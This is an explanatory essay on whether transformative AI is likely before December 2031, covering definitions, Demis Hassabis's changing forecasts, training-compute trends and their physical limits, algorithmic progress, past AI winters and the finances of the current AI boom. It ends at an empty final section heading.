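# Transformative AI timelines: does the evidence support "we don't have five years"?

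## What "we don't have five years" claims

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, mostly as a side interest. Governments now have reason to care about them, because laws, inspectorates and treaties take years to set up, and the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are openly trying to make machines that match people at most mental work. People who want fast action on AI often say "we don't have five years." Others answer that nobody knows the date well enough to say that.

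"We don't have five years" has no single author, and people use it to make two different claims. Some mean that AI will probably transform the economy, science or the balance of power within five years, which, counting from December 2026, means before the end of December 2031. Others mean that the measures society needs will take longer to put in place than the time left. People easily confuse the two, and then mistake an argument against the forecast for an argument against the urgency. But if a town needs fifteen years to build a sea wall and a major flood will probably come in twelve, the town is already short of time, even though it's false that the flood will probably come within five years.

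### What would have to arrive

The forecast needs a thing to forecast, and there are at least three candidates.

Transformative AI is the broadest term. Karnofsky introduced it in 2016, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, to explain the priorities of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His examples include systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, and systems that speed up science enough to bring another transformative technology forward. The term is defined by AI's effects, which, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out, distinguishes it from terms like AGI that describe what a system can do.

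The definition sets a very high threshold, which people miss. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, though he thought this understandable. A hugely profitable product wouldn't qualify, and neither would a decade of poor job prospects for junior programmers. The definition also leaves it unclear which event a forecast date refers to. The industrial revolution took generations, so "transformative AI by 2031" could mean that the AI that will cause the change exists by then, or that the change is already visible. The AI could exist years before the change is visible.

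Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the ability to match skilled humans at most or all cognitive work, but definitions vary in how much they require. The World Economic Forum's expert council on AGI uses a working definition based on human-like cognitive performance across a range of digital settings. Benjamin Larsen, who leads the council's work, said in early 2026 that some systems could already do this to some extent, though without the generality. Other people use the term for AI that might need to rival Einstein.

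The best-known surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes physical work, and it excludes machines that can do a job but cost ten times a worker's wage. But the definition concerns feasibility, so the milestone could be reached before most employers had bought such machines.

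These three need not arrive in a fixed order. An AI that could only do excellent scientific research might transform the world while still being unable to do manual work such as fixing a boiler, so transformative AI would come well before high-level machine intelligence. Or AGI might arrive first, with factories, regulation and habit delaying its effects on the world. One person can therefore consistently predict quite different dates for all three.

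### Hassabis's dates in 2026

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and shared a Nobel Prize for a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. His public statements in 2026 are a good test of how much a predicted date depends on the definition used.

In January, he told the journalist Kantrowitz at Davos that AGI was "five to 10 years" away, or 2031 to 2036 (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). He defined AGI strictly, as a system with every human cognitive ability, including the ability to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He also required physical intelligence like that of athletes. In late spring, in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he put AGI at about 2030, plus or minus a year, but described it only as a "really general artificial intelligence".

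The five-year window closes in December 2031. Hassabis's January range overlaps only the last year of that window, while his Stanford range falls entirely within it. He used the same word both times, a few months apart, but his first statement counts against the five-year forecast and his second supports it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is close, printed the two statements side by side under the title *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) and sided with the January one.

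The different definitions probably explain part of the gap. A system that did all the desk work in a laboratory but couldn't play tennis or start a school of painting might satisfy the Stanford wording, but it would fail the January one badly. A World Economic Forum panel at the same Davos meeting gives some support for this. The moderator reminded Hassabis that he had once given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. Her wording left out physical abilities, and he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". So at one meeting he stood by a 50% chance by about 2030 and also gave a range that begins in 2031.

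They can't explain all of it, though. By October, Hassabis had moved his estimate again. In *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Mint, he still defines AGI as the full cognitive range of the human brain, but he expects it in two to three years and says, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." That is at least mostly a change of mind. The profile puts his estimate from earlier in the year at three to five years, which doesn't match what he told Kantrowitz, and Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That is a reason to ask for the definition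 and the probability before relying on his dates, though it doesn't make them insincere.

### Medians, probabilities and conditions

Forecasters usually report a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Hassabis's "50% by the end of the decade" is a median of about 2030, which leaves a 50% chance of later dates, perhaps much later. His "2030 plus or minus a year" sounds more precise but is less informative in one way, because he didn't say whether he was 50% or 95% confident in that range.

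Judging the five-year forecast requires a different number, the probability that transformative AI arrives by December 2031. If "probably" means more than half, the forecast matches the views of people whose median arrival date is before then, but not of anyone else. Someone with a later median may still see a substantial chance of arrival within five years. The size of that chance depends on their whole probability distribution, but a simple case gives a rough idea.

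Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year, *p*, given that it hasn't happened yet. The chance of getting through *m* years without arrival is (1 − *p*)^*m*. If *m* is the median, that chance is one half, so 1 − *p* = 2^(−1/*m*). Getting through five years then has a chance of 2^(−5/*m*), and

P(within 5 years) = 1 − 2^(−5/*m*).

This five-year probability comes to about 25% if the median is 12 years away and about 13% if it is 24 years away. So someone who thinks transformative AI will most likely come around 2050 or later can consistently give it a better than one in ten chance of coming before the end of 2031.

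This is an illustration, not a forecaster's estimate, and a constant yearly chance is a crude assumption. The formula overstates the chance in the early years if several hard problems must be solved one after another, but understates it if arrival is likely because of the current surge in spending and computing power and that surge can't last. Still, the formula shows that a distant median can be consistent with a serious near-term chance.

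Many forecasts are also conditional. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A superhuman AI researcher here means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Leaving out the condition changes the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by December 2031 if nobody slows AI down, a 20% chance if somebody does, and a 30% chance of a slowdown. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The same forecaster therefore thinks arrival by that date is probable if nobody slows AI down, but slightly less likely than not overall.

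The condition makes this kind of warning hard to score as a forecast. If the warning persuades governments to act, the event doesn't happen on time, and the forecaster looks wrong because governments listened.

A superhuman AI researcher is also a milestone inside a company, and the further steps between it and an industrial revolution might be slow. On the World Economic Forum panel, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects fast progress, named chip manufacture and model training time as things that AI can't simply speed up. Hassabis added that in the natural sciences somebody may still have to run the experiment. The AI commentator Zvi's general complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that "different people are talking about different things," is about right.

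### Preparation when the date is unknown

The preparation claim also depends on how long the measures take, which people who make the claim seldom state. Suppose again that the median is 12 years and the chance of arrival is constant from year to year, and that a country needs ten years to prepare. If it starts now, the chance that AI arrives before it is ready is 1 − 2^(−10/12), or about 44%. If it waits five years to start, the chance is about 58%. The chance that AI arrives within five years is only 25%, so the forecast that it will do so fails, but it is still fair to say "we don't have five years to spend waiting".

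A column in the South African Daily Maverick in late 2026 makes roughly this argument. Its author, who works between AI research and government, says it takes years to build research capacity and credible ways of testing AI systems, and to work out what to do about incomes if machines take over much of the work. The columnist concedes that the faster forecasts may be wrong, but objects to plans that assume decades. Zvi, whose timelines are much shorter, asks for something similar. He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail should the crucial events come later.

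Someone can also accept the forecast and reject the preparation claim. If transformative AI comes in 2031 and the only measure needed is a reporting rule that a legislature can pass in one session, there is enough time. Anyone who says five years is too short should therefore specify what preparation they mean. Even if the preparation takes a long time, starting early doesn't help if the early work will be useless. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that "we don't have long to prepare", but according to McDowell's transcript he also said that any rule written two years earlier would by now be "ancient history" and almost certainly the wrong rule. That objection is strong against detailed technical requirements. It seems much weaker against the preparations in the *Daily Maverick* column, since trained evaluators and a working research base don't go out of date in the same way.

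### The main positions

*AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported open disagreement among the field's best-known figures in January, and that disagreement continues.

Some people think transformative AI will arrive soon. Amodei, for example, says he finds it very hard to see how AI with a Nobel laureate's abilities across many fields could take longer than a few years.

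Others hold that arrival is probably distant because AI at work inside companies falls far short of what the influential forecasts and benchmarks project, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Marcus also thinks AGI won't come this decade and that nobody is close. His view still leaves room for arrival within five years, since the decade ends before then and the January range he endorses starts in 2031.

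Still others hold that transformative AI could plausibly be anywhere from a couple of years to several decades away, so planning around any single year is a mistake.

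## The training-compute graph and its limits to 2030

People who expect transformative AI soon often start from a graph of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The graph plots each model's training compute against its release date. The largest models have followed a roughly straight upward line for years while AI got far better, which can lead people to extend the line and expect AI to keep improving at the same pace.

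The graph of training compute has a logarithmic axis because the numbers are too spread out for an ordinary one. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took around 2 × 10^25. If an ordinary axis put Grok 4 a metre above the floor, GPT-4 would be at four centimetres and GPT-2, from 2019, at a few thousandths of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis, each step up means ten times as much compute, and a straight line means exponential growth, as Poleg explains in *Frontier training compute*.

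The slope gives the growth rate. If *C* is the compute of the largest models and *t* is time in years, a straight line means

log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *bt*,

so *C* multiplies by 10^*b* every year. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a slope of 0.7. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, compute has grown 5x a year, or doubled every 5.2 months.

A logarithmic axis also makes large misses look small. When each step on the axis is a factor of ten, a training run half as big as the trend predicts is only 0.3 of a step below the line, and most people won't notice that. The graph can look nearly straight while growth slows quite a lot.

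### Money, chips and time

Developers have raised training compute by using more chips at once, using better chips and training for longer. The simplest split of this growth is between spending and performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has risen 3.5x a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x a year, close to the measured 5x, though the match is partly luck because the chip figure covers a shorter period.

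The spending figure includes the effect of longer training, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. That leaves growth of about 2.5x a year in spending on chips running in parallel.

So most of the growth in training compute comes from rising spending. If spending on training runs stopped growing, better chips alone would raise compute by about half each year, or roughly 7x over five years.

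Longer training runs will probably be the first source of compute growth to run out. A developer who starts a very long run commits to the methods and chips available at the start, while a rival who starts later with better ones can finish at the same time with a better model. Epoch AI therefore thinks runs longer than about nine months aren't worth it, and expects frontier training runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, unless developers add chips faster, growth in training compute will fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

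### Five more years of the same line

Growing 5x a year for five years would multiply training compute by 3,125. Small differences in the rate change that total a lot. The 90% interval for the rate is 4x to 6x a year, which gives a five-year total between 1,024x and 7,776x. At 3.6x a year, the total is only about 600x.

If we start from Grok 4's compute in December 2026, growth of 3,125x would mean a training run of about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in December 2031. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024), the best-known attempt to find the physical limits, concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but only 400 times Grok 4's. The projection for December 2031 is about eight times higher than Epoch's figure for 2030.

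The study covers four possible limits. In the table, an H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI hardware, a gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
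| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Current chip networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency also limits training, because each training step has to wait for the one before. Extra chips let a developer process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data helps less and less. This limits how much useful training a developer can do in a few months, however many chips it has.

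Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on training runs. Its calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, the run drew 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger but should need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. More efficient chips should cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2, and a longer run by a factor of 3, for a combined factor of 24.

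US data centre capacity might grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with about 60 GW going to ordinary computing and 30 GW left for AI. If the best-supplied company has a third of that 30 GW and uses 80% of its share for one training run, the run gets about 8 GW. That's enough, but the full range of 2 to 45 GW includes many outcomes that would be too low. The study examined what was technically feasible and mostly left open whether companies would pay for it.

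### Where the limits stand in 2026

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites are now close to 1 GW. If that pace continued, a single site would reach 6 GW around the start of 2029, earlier than the 2024 study assumed.

The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If its chips ran for nine months at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed (about 10^15 operations a second per H100-equivalent), the site could complete a training run of about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. That would be 28 times Grok 4's compute, but a fourteenth of the 2030 figure.

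Construction time is one reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that bigger clusters take longer to build, and gave as an example Meta's Hyperion site, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and put the usual build time for a gigawatt site at about two years. Construction has therefore been faster than the paper implied. Even so, going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months would mean doubling about every eleven months, whereas Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A company may still announce a larger site.

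Longer-run data also suggest that the recent pace is unusual. The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If that trend continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, a projection quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That power draw is close to the 10 GW that a single local network is unlikely to exceed, according to the 2024 study.

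Chip supply is growing more slowly than the training-compute trend. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

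Training compute has so far been able to grow 5x a year, much faster than the chip supply, because the leading companies have taken a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of that year. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the whole industry's.

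This seems to me a more serious problem for the five-year claim than any single item in the table. To keep the leading companies growing at 4x after that, capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year from an already huge level. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. For now, the leaders' budgets are still rising, with Anthropic's compute spending growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

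The outlook for data is less clear. In the 2024 study, the high estimate of the largest training run that the available data would allow is more than 3,000 times the low one. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, expects developers to run short of data from 2027, and estimates that the largest model of 2028 would ideally need 4.5 times as much data as it will have. For the largest model of 2031, the estimate is 15 times as much. Developers can train on the same text several times, with diminishing returns. They can also have a model attempt many maths or coding problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on those. This second method works best where a computer can check the answer.

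Nesov guesses that training compute will be about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. These guesses rest on hardware plans and many assumptions, but they illustrate how growth might slow. Compute would grow 170x in five years, at nearly 4x a year until 2028 and a little over 2x a year after that. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and argues that current trends can continue to 2030. It lists changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI automating its own research as the most likely reasons that growth would depart from those trends.

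### Better algorithms

Developers also need less compute each year to get the same result, because algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a result that took 900 units of compute takes 300 a year later and 100 the year after. With raw compute growing 5x a year, "effective compute", the product of the two, grows 15x a year.

Nobody knows well how fast methods are improving. Epoch AI uses 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x. A later estimate is about 6x, and another is 16x to 60x. At 16x a year, better methods would matter more than all the new data centres.

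Much of the disagreement about the rate of algorithmic progress comes from what people measure. A test of how well a model predicts text would naturally give a lower figure, because it leaves out the gains from later training that teaches the model to reason or use tools. Benchmark scores include those gains. The highest estimates come from measuring how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older leading one. This comparison attributes to algorithms any gains from better data or from training on a stronger model's answers. Newer models can also catch up very fast while the leading models improve much more slowly. Some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones, so there may be no single rate of progress.

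Even under the low estimate, in which raw compute stops at 400 times Grok 4's, effective compute would rise almost 100,000x if methods also improved 3x a year for five years (243x in total). But researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips, so a slowdown in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

### Turning compute into dates

To get from compute to a date, a forecaster has to know how much compute it would take to train a transformative model. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to work this out in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She used biology to estimate the amount, then estimated when somebody could afford it, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

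The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. If the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history at about 10^41 operations. She gave the most weight to anchors in between, which estimate the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. That amount depends heavily on how long the model must act before it finds out whether it did well. Training takes relatively little computation if feedback comes within seconds, but vastly more if it takes months to learn whether a plan worked.

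Her median estimate for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

The weakest assumption is that the brain is a good guide to how much compute a machine needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that evolution and engineers may reach the same ability by very different routes. For example, the lifetime anchor, taken literally, implies that 10^24 FLOP should be enough for transformative AI, but Grok 4 used about 500 times that without transforming the world. Cotra never took the anchor literally and gave it little weight, but the rest of the range is so wide that it's hard to see what observation would count against the method.

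The report underestimated algorithmic progress. It assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, a gain of 4x to 8x in six years. At 3x a year, the gain is about 700x. Correcting this error alone would bring the date a good deal closer if the anchors were right, but it isn't evidence that they were.

### Todd's argument from inputs

In 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked how long AI developers could keep increasing their inputs, rather than how much compute AGI needs. He concluded that growth could continue at about the current pace until between 2028 and 2032.

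He thought big technology companies could afford a training run on the scale people then imagined for GPT-6, at about $10 billion. The next tenfold increase would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions. AI chips might use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would use over 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many, but making fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. The number of researchers can't keep multiplying forever either. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and keeping up the same rate of progress takes ever more researchers as the easy discoveries run out.

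Todd therefore expects that either AI will become good enough by about 2028–2032 to help develop its successors and bring in the money for further training, or progress will slow. He put the odds at roughly 50:50, but said his estimate could be anywhere from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

If he's right, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is highest while the inputs are growing fastest and drops afterwards, whereas the simple formula in the previous section assumed it was the same every year. Someone could then see the next five years as special because they think AGI has an even chance of arriving by about 2031, but may well take decades if it hasn't arrived by then.

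I find the first half of this argument convincing, because the 2026 estimates of how soon OpenAI and Anthropic will run out of other people's chips to take over fit Todd's window well. I find the second half less convincing. That growth must slow around 2030 is no reason to think the compute available by then will be enough. Whether it will be depends on how close AI already is to doing research, which needs other evidence.

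The slowdown might also be gentler than "AGI or a slump" suggests. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips can keep growing for years, as Epoch AI notes, and companies can keep finding better methods. Todd calculated that if compute and algorithms improved by only 50% a year, a leap like GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. His figure is about right if 50% is the combined rate, but if each improves by 50%, the leap would take about seven years.

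### What the graph leaves out

The graph shows how much compute developers use to train models, but not how capable those models are. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

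Changes in method can matter more than the trend in compute. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models in September 2024. Models without that kind of training have improved only 6 points a year, by Epoch AI's figures. An outside investigation at Anthropic likewise concluded that compute did not cause that company's recent speed-up.

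Compute still matters. The usual figures count only the final training run, and Epoch AI points out that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A company may get better models by moving chips from one large run to thousands of small tests. The graph would then show a slowdown in training compute while the company's total compute kept growing.

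Some points on the graph are estimates, because companies often don't publish their training compute. For some models, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for identifying which models are probably large, but using them as evidence that more compute produces higher scores would be circular.

The most recent part of the graph is the least reliable. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025, and there seem to be no public figures for the closed frontier models of 2026 beyond guesses like Nesov's. Versions that plot the largest run so far, like Poleg's, can't fall, so they would stay flat whether companies had stopped scaling up or had only stopped publishing figures. The spending figures make it much more likely that companies have only stopped publishing. Still, any extension of the line to 2031 starts from Grok 4, which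 came out in July 2025.

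## Past AI winters and the chance of another

Training compute can keep growing only while somebody pays for it, and AI has lost its funding before. In an "AI winter", funding for AI and interest in it collapse after unmet promises. Most accounts list two, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 through the 1990s. A third that started in the next year or two might delay transformative AI past December 2031.

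### The 1970s

Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be technically able to do every human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Governments paid for most of the research because there were few AI products to sell. In the US, much of the money came from the Defense Department's research agency ARPA (later DARPA), which gave large sums to a few laboratories without requiring particular results.

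Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English, but they had picked the 49 sentences themselves and the program had a vocabulary of only 250 words. Researchers then found that a program often can't choose the right sense of a word without some information about the subject of the sentence. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of scientists advising the US government, concluded that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. The government had spent about $20 million on the work, and funding then all but stopped.

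In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. In 1973 he argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities grows explosively. A program that chooses among ten moves at each step faces a hundred sequences if it looks two moves ahead, and ten billion if it looks ten ahead. The government then ended its support for AI at most British universities, and large-scale funding didn't return until 1983.

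The American cuts were partly political. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. ARPA had also lost patience. It was paying Carnegie Mellon University $3 million a year for speech-understanding research and hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. The researchers produced one that understood words only in a particular order, and ARPA cancelled the contract in 1974.

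These cuts mostly hit a few famous laboratories. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the field as a whole kept growing. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, much faster than that of the society itself. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that people gave up on AI, but membership measures interest and doesn't show how much better the research would have gone with more money.

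### The boom and bust of the 1980s

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules, tested them on cases and went back to the specialist when the program got one wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three companies, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, companies around the world were spending over $1 billion on AI, mostly on their own AI departments.

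Governments also invested. In 1981 Japan set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason like people. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the US in computing unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Defense Department eventually spent $1 billion. Its planners assumed existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers got faster, and chose a self-driving military vehicle as one of the tests.

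At a 1984 conference, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years in which Strategic Computing failed, Japan gave up, the start-ups closed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He mentioned that some people were calling this the "AI Winter". He called it unlikely, but much of it happened.

The hardware market collapsed first. Several companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. By 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp about as well, and the half-billion-dollar industry disappeared within about a year. Only one product had failed, and the cheaper computers were good for AI research.

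Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, then had to hire other experts to maintain them, Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. The programs couldn't learn, and an unusual input could lead to an absurd mistake. Haigh contrasts them with relational databases, which also started as an unproven academic idea in the same period but became standard in business.

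Jack Schwarz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and made deep cuts. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of that year. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 with its main goals unmet.

Research continued anyway. DARPA's speech recognition work progressed well, and later self-driving cars built on some of the research behind the abandoned vehicle. A later column in Communications of the ACM describes how researchers elsewhere moved towards methods based on probability and revived neural networks, usually under the name "machine learning". Today's AI systems descend from those networks.

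Interest in AI didn't fully recover until the 2010s, but lack of money probably doesn't explain most of the delay. The turning point was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition competition in 2012. Its creators trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards, according to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a book excerpt. No computer in 1987 came close to the computing power of those two cards, so more generous funders couldn't simply have bought the same result 25 years earlier.

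### Three events that people call a winter

People now use "winter" for a funding collapse, a capability plateau and a deliberate slowdown, which would have very different effects on timelines.

In a funding collapse, investors stop paying for growth. Researchers keep their knowledge and existing chips still work, so the main effect is that compute grows more slowly.

A capability plateau is a marked slowing of AI's gains in ability, which can happen even while investment remains high. It could delay transformative AI the most, because it lasts until somebody finds a better method, and nobody can say how long that will take. Obsolete replies that if current methods fail, the industry will redeploy its resources, now much larger than before, to look for others. That should shorten a plateau, but money doesn't guarantee a breakthrough, as Japan's $850 million showed.

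A deliberate slowdown by companies or governments delays AI by roughly as long as it lasts, or somewhat less if chips and methods keep improving in the meantime. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe.

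Outsiders can mistake one kind of slowdown for another. After OpenAI released GPT-4, it took a year for another company to produce a better model. Excitement faded, though progress continued. More recently, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anyone who knew only that the model was late might have concluded that Anthropic had run out of ideas or money.

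### The case for a bust

We can't get a usable probability from the history. If we count two funding collapses in the 70 years since 1956, the chance of one starting in any five-year period is about 13%. If Haigh is right that only the second was real, the chance is about 7%. But both earlier AI booms ended badly, which would suggest a higher chance if they are the right comparison. The finances of the current boom are a better guide than any of these figures.

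Gary Marcus argues that the industry has bet a trillion dollars on the false premise that language models will become generally intelligent if companies make them big enough. The sum is not exaggerated, since Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

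His accusation rests on two predictions, one about technology and one about money, and either could be right without the other. Language models might never become AGI but still write software well enough for the revenue to pay for the data centres. Or they might be on the way to AGI while competition keeps prices so low that investors lose their money.

The gap between investment and income has been huge. In August 2025, large technology companies were on course to invest about $364 billion in AI that year. OpenAI had projected revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024, according to *Beyond the AI Hype* by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Growth of 3–4x a year, Benjamin Todd's figure for OpenAI, implies about $11–15 billion in 2025. This comparison overstates the gap, since the technology companies also use AI in their own products. Still, the think tank cites an estimate that OpenAI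 might not bring in more cash than it spends until 2029. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

Anthropic's contracts make it more vulnerable. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that seven of the largest total $630 billion, and that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that. If its customers leave, it still has to pay about $441 billion for computing power it may not need. It does have some ways out, such as ending its deal with SpaceX, which it can do from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

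Suppliers also finance their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and its share price rises, so it can afford to invest again. No outside customer has yet paid for anything. If outside customers never come, the chip maker loses both the sales and the investment.

Anthropic has deals of this kind. When it went public, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, and all six supply AI chips or computing power. Amazon owns a stake worth more than $100 billion and has a $110 billion contract to supply Anthropic until 2036. A fall in AI shares could therefore hurt Anthropic and the companies that might rescue it at the same time.

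### What Anthropic's accounts add

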